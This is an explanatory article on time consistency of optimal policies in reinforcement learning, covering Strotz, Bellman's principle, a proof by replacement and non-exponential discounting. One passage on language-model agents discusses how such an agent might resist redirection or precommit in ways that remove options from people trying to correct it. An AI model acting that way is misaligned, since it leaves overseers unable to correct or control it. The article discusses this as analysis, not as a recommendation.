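# Time consistency of optimal policies in reinforcement learning, and what breaks it

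## What does it mean for an agent's plan to be time-consistent?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earns as much numerical reward as possible. A plan that is best at the start is time-consistent if it is still best, by the agent's own standard, at every later point it reaches. Economists also call this property dynamic consistency. They have studied it since the 1950s, mostly in people who save, spend and put off chores, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work. In the standard setting of reinforcement learning, exactly optimal plans are time-consistent by Bellman's principle of optimality.

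### The basic terms

A host has guests coming on Thursday, and on Monday her kitchen is dirty. She must clean it one evening before they arrive. The grease hardens, so the job takes 40 minutes on Monday, 60 on Tuesday and 90 on Wednesday. The *state* is the situation she faces, here the day and whether the kitchen is clean. Her *action* each evening is either to clean or to leave it. A *reward* is a number that follows each action, here minus the minutes she spends cleaning, so an evening off brings zero. The *episode* is the whole run of steps, from Monday until the guests arrive.

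A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Clean as soon as the kitchen is dirty" is one, and "leave it until Wednesday" is another. Such a policy can use only the information in the state. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto therefore require the state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If Monday's cleaning would leave the host too tired to work on Tuesday, her tiredness belongs in the state. A decision problem that meets this requirement is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP.

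The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards usually counting for less. The standard way to shrink them is to multiply by a constant γ, the *discount factor*, once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an hour of cleaning tomorrow weighs as much as 54 minutes today. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two purposes for the discount factor. It keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. One can also read it as an assumption that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ. The *value function* gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. For the host with a dirty kitchen on Tuesday and γ = 0.9, cleaning at once has a value of −60, and waiting until Wednesday has a value of −81. An optimal policy is one with the highest value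 from the start.

### The definition

Let Vₜ(π, s) be the expected return of following policy π from state s, with rewards weighted as the agent weights them at time t. Let π* be a policy with the highest V₀ from the starting state. π* is time-consistent if, at every later time t and in every state s that π* reaches with positive probability, no other policy has a higher Vₜ from s.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, express the same idea as a condition on preferences. If two plans begin with the same step and differ afterwards, a time-consistent agent ranks them the same way before and after taking that step.

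A plan can be time-consistent even if the agent's own standard for judging it isn't sensible. Suppose the host discounts steeply, with γ = 0.6. On Monday, cleaning that day counts as 40 minutes, cleaning on Tuesday as 36 and cleaning on Wednesday as 32.4, so she plans to clean on Wednesday. On Tuesday, cleaning at once counts as 60 minutes and waiting counts as 54, so she keeps to her plan and cleans on Wednesday. Her plan is time-consistent, even though she spends 90 minutes on a job that could have taken 40.

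### Strotz's problem

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who chooses the best plan for consuming a fixed stock over time will follow it when free to reconsider. He ruled out the usual reasons for changing a plan by assuming that the person faces no risk and correctly predicts their future desires and means. He concluded that the person will generally abandon the plan anyway. The problem arises when the weight on a future pleasure depends on its distance from the present, because that distance shrinks as time passes. Only a discount function that falls at a constant rate, as in exponential discounting, avoids the problem in general.

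In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) ask the reader to choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They write that virtually everyone asked in February would take the seven hours, but that on the morning of 1 April most people are apt to put the work off. Suppose the host has a simple version of this bias and counts tonight's effort in full and all later effort at half.

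| Evening of cleaning | Minutes needed | Weight as judged on Monday | Weight as judged on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 | 40 | – |
| Tuesday | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Wednesday | 90 | 45 | 45 |

On Monday, an agent's best plan is to clean her kitchen on Tuesday. On Tuesday, her best plan is to clean it on Wednesday, even though she has learned nothing new and the kitchen is as dirty as she expected.

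What she does depends on how much of this she foresees. A *naive* planner assumes that her later selves will carry out the plan. The naive host puts off the kitchen on Monday and again on Tuesday, then spends 90 minutes on it on Wednesday, the option she ranked worst of the three on Monday. Strotz calls such a person a "spendthrift". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the same pattern in someone who always means to save for retirement but, as each chance to save approaches, prefers one more small indulgence first.

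A *sophisticated* planner predicts what her later selves will do and plans around it. The sophisticated host reasons backwards. She knows that she would put the job off on Tuesday, so she compares 40 minutes of cleaning tonight with a Wednesday job that weighs 45, and cleans tonight. Strotz called this consistent planning: the planner chooses the best plan among those she will actually follow. The host keeps to her plan, but the optimal plan by Monday's standard is to clean on Tuesday, and that plan is still time-inconsistent because she would not follow it. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) shows that Strotz's model may not be well defined when there are infinitely many choices, and proposes an approximation for that case.

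The remaining response is *precommitment*, in which the planner changes the later situation so that the later self has to comply. On Monday the host might hand a friend a sum of money that she forfeits if the kitchen is still dirty on Tuesday night. If the forfeit is large enough, she cleans on Tuesday, as in the plan she preferred on Monday. On Monday she weighs that plan at 30, against 40 for the sophisticated alternative, so she would accept up to ten minutes of immediate effort to make the arrangement. Strotz opened his paper with Odysseus asking his crew to bind him, and added an example from his own life. He took his salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought people would precommit far more often if the future were certain, but since it is not, they will also give something up to keep their options open.

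O'Donoghue and Rabin treat the demand for commitment devices as evidence that people are at least partly sophisticated, because a naive person would see no need for them. They also found that foresight can leave people worse off. When the reward comes first and the cost later, a sophisticated person who expects to give in later sees less point in holding out now, so she gives in sooner. A naive person waits longer because she wrongly believes she will keep resisting.

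This kind of bias does not change every plan. If Wednesday's cleaning took 130 minutes instead of 90, the half-weighting host would still plan on Monday to clean on Tuesday. On Tuesday she would weigh waiting at 65 minutes and starting at once at 60, so she would clean as planned. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, therefore call a discounting scheme time-consistent only if the optimal policies are the same at every time step in all environments. An agent whose discounting fails this test can still carry out its best plan in the environment it faces.

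### What time consistency is not

A time-consistent agent may change course when it learns something. Time inconsistency in Strotz's sense is a change of plan that new information doesn't explain. Suppose a host plans on Monday to clean her kitchen for guests, and they cancel on Tuesday. She can leave the kitchen dirty and still follow her plan if Monday's best policy already included that response to a cancellation, because a policy covers every state, including the one in which nobody is coming.

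Time consistency is also different from having constant tastes. The half-weighting host's plan fails because she applies the same rule every evening, full weight for tonight and half for later. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, calls this constancy time invariance, meaning that preferences depend only on how far away things are from the moment of judging. An agent can also be time-consistent without being time-invariant. Strotz imagined looking forward to champagne on his birthday, 26 September. If he cares about the date and not the delay, then on 16 September he wants champagne in ten days and on 17 September he wants it in nine. His wishes change daily when described in terms of delay, but he never disagrees with his earlier self about what should happen on the 26th. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point in *Time consistency and stationarity* with a wish about wine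 on day 10.

Halevy adds a third property, stationarity, which holds when delaying two dated payments equally does not change how a person ranks them on a given day. He proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. He then tested students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later, both when the earlier payment was immediate and when it was four weeks away, and chose again four weeks later. More than half were time-consistent, but only three quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the students who reversed themselves had stationary preferences, so by Halevy's theorem their preferences must have changed between the two sittings. A broken plan is therefore not enough to show a bias toward the present.

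A group may be unable to have both constant preferences and a time-consistent plan. Millner and Heal consider people who share a stream of consumption, discount it at different rates and decide by a weighted sum of their preferences. The group's plan stays consistent only if the weights shift over time toward the more patient members. Suppose two partners start with equal weights and have yearly discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. The more patient partner's weight must then rise to about 64 per cent after one year and 76 per cent after two. If the weights stay fixed, the group will depart from its earlier plan, although neither partner would do so alone.

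Time consistency is also different from predictability. Anyone who knows the naive host can predict that she will clean on Wednesday, although she doesn't expect to herself. A time-consistent agent can be hard to predict, because an optimal policy may choose at random between equally good actions or respond to events that an observer cannot see.

### Agents built from language models

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text, then train it further by reinforcement learning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the model as the policy, the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. In this second stage, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as repairing a software fault. A second model trained to judge responses, or an automatic check such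 as running the software's tests, scores each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. Large-scale training repeats this process over many tasks. When the model works as an agent, a single attempt may include a long series of commands and file edits before it is scored.

Nothing in this loop checks whether the model, halfway through a task, would still endorse the plan it began with. Changing plans midway can limit how capable such an agent is. In an extreme example from Lattimore and Hutter, at each step an agent can either take a reward or move on for nothing, and the reward on offer grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. The agent counts only the next two steps. At the first step it moves on, planning to take 2/3 at the second. But at the second step 3/4 is only one step away,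 so it moves on again. It does this forever and gets nothing. An agent with a constant discount factor below 1 takes the reward after a finite number of steps. Long tasks are often similar, in that an agent gets the reward only if it eventually does what it planned.

Time consistency could also make an agent harder to redirect. A time-consistent plan still scores highest by the agent's own standard at every step, so following an instruction to do something else means accepting a lower score, unless that standard also gives weight to following new instructions. How far this applies to trained language models depends on whether they pursue anything like a stable objective across a task, which the definition alone does not establish. Inconsistency is not a reliable source of safety either. A planner that expects to change its mind later, and dislikes the prospect, has Strotz's reason to precommit,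 and precommitting removes options that its later self, or anyone trying to correct it, might have wanted to use.

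## Why are exactly optimal policies time-consistent?

The host with the dirty kitchen gave up her plan because she weighed the remaining evenings differently on Tuesday than she had on Monday. An agent with exponential discounting weighs them in the same proportions on both days, so its best plan at the start is still its best plan later. If the agent could replace the rest of its plan with something better at some later point, the same replacement would have improved the whole plan at the start, so the original plan would not have been the best one.

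*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a search for the lowest-cost route on a map from point a to point h. The route through d and e costs 8 + 3 + 8 = 19, but a detour from e to h costs only 7. Taking the detour brings the total cost down to 18, so the original route was already a mistake at a. A driver who follows the 18 route and reconsiders at e will find nothing to change.

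### Bellman's principle and equation

In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), Richard Bellman started from the problem that a planner soon has too many possible sequences of decisions to compare, since ten options at each of twenty steps make 10²⁰ sequences. He pointed out that the planner needs only a rule that gives the right decision for the current state. His *principle of optimality* is that, whatever the first state and the first decisions, the remaining decisions "must constitute an optimal policy" for the state that those first decisions lead to.

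The principle turns one large problem into many small ones. Let V*(s) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s. Then

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

This is the *Bellman optimality equation*, where r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ is the next state. The sum gives the average value of the next state, weighted by these probabilities. The best action now maximizes the immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards.

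V* appears on both sides of the equation, so it isn't obvious that the equation has a solution, or only one. Light (2023), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, proves that there is exactly one when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, given technical conditions that matter only for continuous states. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to an arbitrary guess for V* converges to this solution. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 22 rounds reduce the error to less than a tenth of its original size. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal if and only if its own value function satisfies the equation.

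An optimal policy is time-consistent if it solves the problem at the first state and also at every state reachable from it. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, take this to be the central idea of Bellman's principle.

### An example with two decisions

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 starts in state s₀, where it can take a reward of 113 and stop, or move to state s₁ for no reward. At s₁ it can take 200 immediately or wait one step for 300.

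The Bellman equation lets the agent work backwards. At s₁, taking the money is worth 200 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 300 = 270, so V*(s₁) = 270. At s₀, stopping is worth 113 and moving on is worth 0.9 × 270 = 243, so V*(s₀) = 243. The best plan is to move on and then wait.

| Plan | Value judged at s₀ | Value judged at s₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Take 113 and stop | 113 | – |
| Move on, then take 200 | 180 | 200 |
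| Move on, then wait for 300 | 243 | 270 |

When the agent reaches s₁, both rewards are one step closer, so both remaining options are worth more. Their values have risen by the same factor, 1/0.9, so waiting is still better. With hyperbolic discounting, the weight on a reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows, so an agent facing the same choices can plan to wait and then prefer not to once it reaches s₁.

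### The proof by replacement

Let π* be a policy with the highest value from s₀, and suppose that it reaches some state s at time t with a probability p greater than zero. Suppose also that some other policy π′ does better from s, by an amount δ:

V(π′, s) = V(π*, s) + δ

V needs no time subscript because an exponential discounter assigns a policy the same value from a given state at every date. If the task has a deadline, the state includes the time left.

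We can now build a hybrid plan that follows π* until time t. If the agent is then in state s, the plan switches to π′ for the rest of the episode. Otherwise, it continues with π*. The hybrid plan and π* are identical before time t, so any difference in their returns must come from rewards from time t onward.

Because the return is a sum, it splits at time t into two parts:

G₀ = (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁) + γᵗ(rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

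The first bracket has the same expected value under both plans, and because the rewards are additive, nothing in it affects how much the later rewards count. The comparison therefore depends only on the second bracket.

The second bracket is the return that the agent would calculate at time t. This step requires a constant ratio between successive discount weights. Each weight is γ times the one before it, so moving the evaluation t steps later divides all the remaining weights by the same number, γᵗ. The half-weighting host's weights don't all change by the same factor. On Monday she gives Tuesday and Wednesday a weight of 1/2 each, but on Tuesday she gives Tuesday a weight of 1 and Wednesday a weight of 1/2.

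The last step uses the *law of iterated expectations*. An agent at the start can work out what it expects from time t onward by taking each state it might be in at that time, finding the expected return from there, and averaging these figures by how likely each state is. Light takes this step one period at a time, by writing the value of any plan as its first reward plus the discounted expected value of what follows. The hybrid changes only one figure in the average. State s, which has probability p, is now worth δ more. So

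V(hybrid, s₀) = V(π*, s₀) + γᵗpδ

All three factors in the last term are positive, so the hybrid is better than π* from the start. This contradicts the assumption that π* is optimal from the start, so no such π′ exists and π* is time-consistent.

The hybrid may act differently in the same state on different dates, so π* must also be at least as good as plans that do this. In a Markov decision process, this is not an additional requirement. Light shows that if every state has a best action, a rule based on the current state alone does as well as any plan that depends on the whole history of states and actions.

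The formula also fits the example. Suppose the agent had planned to move on and take the 200, a plan worth 180 at the start. Waiting at s₁ instead raises the value there by δ = 70. The agent reaches s₁ after one step with probability 1, so the gain at the start is 0.9 × 1 × 70 = 63, which brings the value to 243.

Suppose now that moving on leads to s₁ only half the time and otherwise ends the episode with no reward. At the start, planning to take the 200 is then worth 90, and planning to wait is worth 121.5. Replacing the first plan with the second gains 31.5, half as much as before, but it now affects the first decision as well. An agent that was going to take the 200 would do better to stop at s₀ for 113.

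When the theorem applies, Strotz's three kinds of planner therefore behave alike, except that they may break ties differently. A naive agent assumes it will keep to its plan, and it is right. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and finds that they match what it wants now. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, point out that when an agent commits to a plan at the start under the standard objective, no later self wants to deviate from it. Such an agent has no reason to give up anything to bind its later choices, unlike the half-weighting host.

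### Four conditions

Bellman introduced his principle as "intuitive" and derived his equations from it. The operations researcher Eric Denardo, in a passage that Chong and colleagues quote, thought the word "principle" misleading because it suggests "a fundamental truth, not a consequence of more primitive things". The proof above supports him, since it derives time consistency from four more basic assumptions. An agent that violates any of them can be time-inconsistent.

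1. The agent has the same objective at every date, up to scale. Judged from the start, rewards after time t count γᵗ times as much as they do when judged at time t, and multiplying every plan's score by the same positive number leaves the ranking alone. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, show that a discounting scheme is consistent in all environments exactly when the weights at each later date are a rescaled copy of the original ones. An agent that counts every reward in full until a fixed date, and ignores everything after it, therefore passes without discounting exponentially. The condition fails if the weights change shape as time passes, or if the rewards themselves change.

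2. The objective is an expected sum of rewards. A sum lets the proof set aside everything before time t, and an expectation lets it improve one state without affecting how much the others count. A penalty on variance breaks the second of these steps. Raising the return in one state moves the overall average, which changes how far the outcomes in every other state lie from it. Lesmana and Pun accordingly list nonlinear functions of an expectation among the sources of inconsistency. A limit that applies to the plan as a whole can have a similar effect, as in an example by Haviv that Chong and colleagues analyse.

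3. The policy may use all relevant information. The hybrid plan works only if the agent can tell, at time t, that it is in state s. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, illustrate this with someone who manages a stock of goods. If the manager fixes a list of orders in advance and an unforeseen disturbance changes the stock, the rest of the list is generally no longer the best. If the plan is instead a rule that sets each order according to the stock on hand, it stays optimal whatever the stock turns out to be. When past disturbances help to predict future ones, the stock level alone isn't enough, and the state has to include those past disturbances as well.

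4. The agent maximises exactly, over all policies. The proof reaches a contradiction only if the hybrid is one of the available policies and π* is truly the best of them. Suppose instead that π* falls short of the best by a small amount ε. The formula then allows a shortfall of up to ε/(γᵗp) in a state that the agent reaches at time t with probability p. With γ = 0.9, a plan within 1 point of the best at the start could be about 287 points below the best in a state that it reaches one time in a hundred at the tenth step. Exactness is hard to achieve in practice. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, notes that reinforcement learning estimates values from sampled experience and can settle on a suboptimal policy without giving any sign of it.

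The four conditions together guarantee consistency in every environment. An agent that violates one of them may still keep to its plan, as the half-weighting host does when she would lose enough by waiting.

### States that the plan never reaches

The gain from replacement is γᵗpδ, which is zero when p is zero, so a policy can be optimal from the start and still do badly in states it never reaches. States that a policy reaches with positive probability from the start are *on-path*, and all others are *off-path*. The theorem covers only on-path states.

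If the chance of reaching s₁ in the risky version of the example falls to 40 per cent, moving on is worth at most 0.4 × 243 = 97.2. The best plan is then to take the 113 and stop, which leaves s₁ off-path. A policy that stops must still specify an action for s₁, but that action doesn't affect its value from s₀. "Stop, but at s₁ wait for the 300" and "stop, but at s₁ take the 200" are both worth 113, so both are optimal. But if the agent is put in s₁, the second policy is worth 70 less than the first by the agent's own standard.

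If the model of the environment is right, the agent never reaches an off-path state. It can reach one only through something the model leaves out, such as a fault, human intervention or a new starting state. Optimality from the original start does not determine what the agent does there.

Bellman wrote something stronger than the theorem: the remaining decisions must be optimal whatever the first decisions were, even if those were bad ones that an optimal policy would never make. A policy that is optimal only from s₀ can break this rule, as the agent that takes 200 does. The rule holds for policies that are optimal from every state, which is how Light defines "optimal". In a Markov decision process, an agent can meet this stricter standard without losing any value at the start, because one policy can maximise the value of every state at once. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary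 Control* (2015) notes that this is not true in general when the agent sees only part of the state.

How an agent behaves off-path therefore depends on how its designers found the policy. Solving the Bellman equation for every state gives an optimal action in each one, on or off the path. Once Gammelli and colleagues have worked backwards from h on their map, they can read off the best route from any point, including points that the best route from a never visits. An agent that learns from its own attempts gets most of its experience in the states that those attempts pass through. Developers can widen that experience by starting some attempts elsewhere. In *Exploring Restart Distributions*, Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) started some of their simulated robots' attempts from states the robots had visited before, so that a tenth of all steps came from such restarts. This was meant to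 help the robots explore, and it improved performance in all four tasks. When an agent keeps a separate table entry for each state, practice in one state cannot harm its behaviour in another, but a neural network doesn't have this separation.

### Ties

If two plans are equally good, the agent can switch between them without loss. If the reward for waiting at s₁ were 222.2 instead of 300, waiting and taking the 200 would both be worth 200 at s₁ and 180 at the start. An agent that planned to wait but then took the 200 would still be time-consistent under the definition, because no other policy was better at any point.

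An optimal policy can also choose randomly between tied actions. It cannot give positive probability to a worse action in a state it reaches, because replacing that action with a better one would raise the policy's value. Randomising therefore never improves on the best fixed choice. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) makes this point for exponential discounting and contrasts it with other discount functions, under which an agent may need to randomise to find a plan its later selves will follow.

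Ties are harmless only if the agent's standard stays the same. Suppose cleaning the kitchen on Wednesday takes the half-weighting host 120 minutes. On Tuesday, cleaning that day and waiting until Wednesday both count as 60 minutes to her, so she doesn't mind which she does. On Monday, the same two options counted as 30 and 60. If she breaks Tuesday's tie by waiting, the result is twice as bad by Monday's standard. Lattimore and Hutter note that when an agent's discounting changes over time, policies that tie under one set of weights can differ in value under another.

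Without discounting, an agent with a fixed standard can choose a best action at every step and still end up with nothing. Let γ = 1, and suppose that a reward of 100 stays available for as long as the agent likes. At every step, taking it now and taking it one step later are equally good, so waiting is always among the best actions. But an agent that always waits never gets the reward. With bounded rewards and γ below 1 this cannot happen, because delaying a positive reward reduces its discounted value. Light limits the proof to that case and notes that problems without discounting need further assumptions. In this example a deadline is enough, since waiting at the last step would then be worth nothing.

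### A fixed reward

The proof assumes that π* and the alternative policies are evaluated by the same reward function throughout. If an operator cut the 300 to 150 while the agent was at s₁, waiting would be worth only 135, and an agent that maximises the new reward would take the 200 without violating the theorem. The theorem also does not show that the agent would try to stop the operator. That depends on how the agent values futures in which its reward changes, which time consistency under a fixed reward does not determine.

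## Which discount functions break the guarantee?

The proof by replacement works for exponential discounting because the agent weighs the remaining rewards in the same proportions at every date. Some discount functions that look very different from an exponential also keep these proportions, but hyperbolic discounting, the best-known alternative, changes them as time passes.

### The exact condition

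Suppose an agent has a separate list of weights for each date, and let dₖ(t) be the weight it gives at date k to a reward that arrives at date t. Under the condition that Lattimore and Hutter prove to be necessary and sufficient, each later list is a rescaled copy of the first. In symbols, for each date k there is a positive number αₖ such that

dₖ(t) = αₖ d₁(t) for every date t from k onward.

One direction of the proof is short, because multiplying every plan's value by the same αₖ leaves the best plan the best.

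For the other direction, Lattimore and Hutter take two lists that are not proportional and build an environment in which the agent changes its mind. If only one of the lists gives a date zero weight, a reward at that date is enough to make the agent's preferences differ between them. Otherwise there must be two dates, t₁ and a later t₂, for which the ratio of weights d(t₂)/d(t₁) differs between the lists. The agent can have a reward of r at t₁ or a reward of 1 at t₂, and it prefers the earlier one whenever r is greater than this ratio. If r is halfway between the two lists' ratios, the agent prefers the earlier reward under one list and the later reward under the other.

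For the half-weighting host, the ratio of Wednesday's weight to Tuesday's is 1 on Monday and ½ on Tuesday, so r = ¾ lies between the two. Suppose she can have 75 on Tuesday or 100 on Wednesday. On Monday she values these at 37.5 and 50, so she plans to wait. On Tuesday she values them at 75 and 50, so she takes the 75. If the Tuesday offer were 40 instead, she would prefer to wait on both days, because 40/100 = 0.4 is below both ratios.

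### Weights that depend only on delay

Strotz considered weights that depend only on how far away a reward is. Let w(n) be the weight on a reward n steps away. At date 1, the rewards due at dates 2, 3 and 4 have weights w(1), w(2) and w(3). At date 2, the same rewards have weights w(0), w(1) and w(2). A consistent agent needs these two sets to be proportional, so there must be a constant γ for which

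w(1) = γw(0), w(2) = γw(1), w(3) = γw(2), …

It follows that w(n) = γⁿw(0), which is exponential discounting, or no discounting if γ = 1. Strotz reached this result in continuous time, for plans without risk. Lattimore and Hutter's version covers discrete time and stochastic environments.

The guarantee also fails for an agent that maximizes only the immediate reward, because γ would have to be zero. On Monday the agent gives Tuesday's reward no weight, so every plan for Tuesday is equally good, including plans it may reject on Tuesday, when that reward is immediate.

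### Consistent weights that are not exponential

If the weights may depend on the calendar date, any list of weights is time consistent, provided that the agent keeps using the same list. Strotz's wish for champagne on 26 September is an example of a date-dependent weight. Lattimore and Hutter show that every time-consistent scheme has this form, apart from rescaling.

A fixed end date also passes the test, as when a worker counts each day's pay in full until her contract ends on Friday. Counting only today's and tomorrow's pay would fail it, because Wednesday's pay would have a weight of 0 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, and no rescaling can turn 0 into 1.

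Lattimore and Hutter's agent that passes up rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on forever has a sliding window of this kind, covering the current step and the next. With a fixed end date at the tenth step, the same agent would move on nine times and then take 10/11. Programs that play two-player games often have a sliding window too, because they search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter observe that this rarely seems to do serious harm, presumably because few games reward such postponement.

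*Power discounting* gives a reward at date t the weight t^(−β), with β above 1. The agent becomes more patient with age. With β = 2, an agent at step 10 gives a reward about four steps away half the weight of an immediate one, and an agent at step 100 does the same for a reward about 41 steps away. Each weight depends on the reward's date and not on how far away it is, so the agent at step 10 already agrees with the choices it will make at step 100.

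Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated such an agent, which knew its environment and planned several steps ahead. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or move one step along a six-step route to a reward of 1,000. For about the first 100 of 200 steps, it always took the 4. Then it began to mix the two, and by the end it was going only for the 1,000. Despite this change, it never took an action that differed from the plan it had made one step earlier.

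Discounts can also depend on what happens. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, mention work by White (2017) and Pitis (2019) in which the discount factor varies with the state. A robot might use 0.99 for an ordinary step and 0.5 for a step across thin ice. Its return is then

G = r₀ + γ(s₀, a₀)r₁ + γ(s₀, a₀)γ(s₁, a₁)r₂ + …

Once the robot has crossed the ice, every remaining reward is multiplied by the same factor of 0.5. Dividing by that factor doesn't change the order of the remaining plans, just as dividing by γᵗ didn't in the proof by replacement. The robot is consistent as long as the factor for a step depends on the step itself and not on how long ago the robot made its plan.

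### Hyperbolic discounting

A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + k × delay), where k is a positive constant. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites many experiments in which humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount in roughly this way. Moghimi and colleagues calculate that, with k = 1, one further step of delay halves the weight of an immediate reward but reduces the weight of a reward nine steps away by only an eleventh. The ratio between successive weights is not constant, so by Strotz's result the agent is time-inconsistent.

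In the earlier example, the agent could stop at s₀ for 113 or move to s₁, where it could take 200 or wait one more step for 300. With a discount factor of 0.9, it moved on and waited. If its weights are instead 1/(1 + 0.8 × delay), they are 1, 0.556 and 0.385 for delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps.

| Plan | Value judged at s₀ | Value judged at s₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Take 113 and stop | 113 | – |
| Move on, then take 200 | 111.1 | 200 |
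| Move on, then wait for 300 | 115.4 | 166.7 |

At s₀ the best plan is still to move on and wait, but at s₁ the agent prefers to take the 200. A naive agent moves on, intending to wait, and then takes the 200, which is the worst of the three plans judged from s₀. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the 200, which is worth only 111.1 at s₀, so it stops there for 113. If it could bind itself to wait, it would give up as much as 2.4 at s₀ to do it.

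The reversal follows the construction in Lattimore and Hutter's proof. The ratio of the last reward's weight to the middle reward's weight is 0.692 from s₀ and 0.556 from s₁. The ratio of the early reward to the late one, 200/300 or 0.667, lies between these values. Any early reward between about 167 and 208 would also have caused the reversal.

In simulations by Lamont and colleagues, exponential discounting produced no inconsistent actions at any of the ten discount factors they tried. Of the eleven hyperbolic constants they tried, only 1.8 produced inconsistent actions, one at each of the 200 steps. At each step the agent took the reward of 4 and planned to set out for the reward of 1,000 straight afterwards. It earned 792 in total, while an agent that always went for the large reward earned 33,000. The value of 1.8 is doubtful, because a larger constant means less patience in the formula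 that Lamont and colleagues give, but their agent was more patient above 1.8 than below it. Still, the theory does predict this kind of endless postponement.

### Plans that later selves will follow

The sophisticated agent's policy is to stop at s₀ and to take the 200 if it ever reaches s₁. This is an *equilibrium policy*, meaning that no single date's self can do better, by its own weights, by changing its action at that date while the other selves keep to the policy. When a task has a last step, an agent can find an equilibrium policy by reasoning backwards from that step.

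Another discount function cannot always reproduce this behaviour. Suppose the reward for taking the money at s₁ were 100 instead of 200. The agent at s₁ would then wait, since 166.7 is more than 100, so the sophisticated agent at s₀ would move on. It therefore picks the 300 over the 113 when the reward at s₁ is 100, but the 113 over the 300 when it is 200, although the rewards and delays of those two plans are the same in both cases. An agent that adds up weighted rewards cannot do this unless the two plans tie. Lattimore and Hutter prove the general point with a single environment in which chance leads to one of two such cases.

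If the task never ends, there is no last step to start from. Lattimore and Hutter instead remove all rewards after some date, find an equilibrium policy for the shortened task, and then move the date later and later. Because the agent has finitely many actions and observations, they can choose a sequence of these policies that agree over longer and longer stretches. The sequence's limit is an equilibrium policy for the whole task, provided that very late rewards matter little.

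There may be more than one equilibrium policy. The agent with the two-step window has exactly two deterministic ones, one that takes the reward at odd steps and one that takes it at even steps. Under the odd policy, the agent at step 1 takes 1/2, because if it moved on, its next self would move on too and the next reward would arrive outside the window. Under the even policy, it moves on because its next self will take 2/3. The self at step 1 prefers the even policy and can select it by moving on. Lattimore and Hutter say that surprisingly little research has examined how the selves should settle on one equilibrium, and they count this problem as another reason to use consistent weights.

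*Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008) models a series of governments that divide a country's output between consumption and investment. Each government discounts the future at a different rate from its citizens, which makes the best plan time-inconsistent. The model has a range of equilibria, each leading to a different long-run stock of capital. Which one occurs depends on what each government expects its successors to do. If the governments and the citizens discount at the same rate, there is only one equilibrium.

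An equilibrium policy may also need to depend on the date or choose at random. Suppose the half-weighting host has no guests coming and no deadline. Cleaning the kitchen takes her 60 minutes on any evening, and leaving it dirty causes her 20 minutes of inconvenience each evening. If she expects to clean tomorrow, leaving it tonight counts as 20 + ½ × 60 = 50 minutes, so she leaves it. If she expects never to clean, the inconvenience adds up without limit, so she cleans tonight. Therefore neither "always clean" nor "never clean" is an equilibrium. But suppose she cleans with probability ½ each evening. If she leaves the kitchen tonight, she can expect 60 minutes of cleaning later and, on average, one more evening of inconvenience. Leaving it counts as 20 + ½ × 80 = 60 minutes, the same as cleaning, so she gains nothing by departing from the policy. Cleaning on alternate evenings is also an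 equilibrium, but that policy depends on the date as well as the state of the kitchen.

Lattimore and Hutter's existence theorem allows the policy to depend on the whole history, which reconciles it with results that seem to contradict it. Ekeland and Lazrak cite a problem by Peleg and Yaari that, despite its finite horizon, has no equilibrium among deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. It does have one among policies that use the history.

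### Algorithms that look for an equilibrium

*Policy iteration*, a standard method for solving an ordinary MDP, calculates the value of the current policy, switches in each state to the action that looks best by those values, and repeats. Each round produces a policy at least as good as the last in every state, so the policies move towards the optimum.

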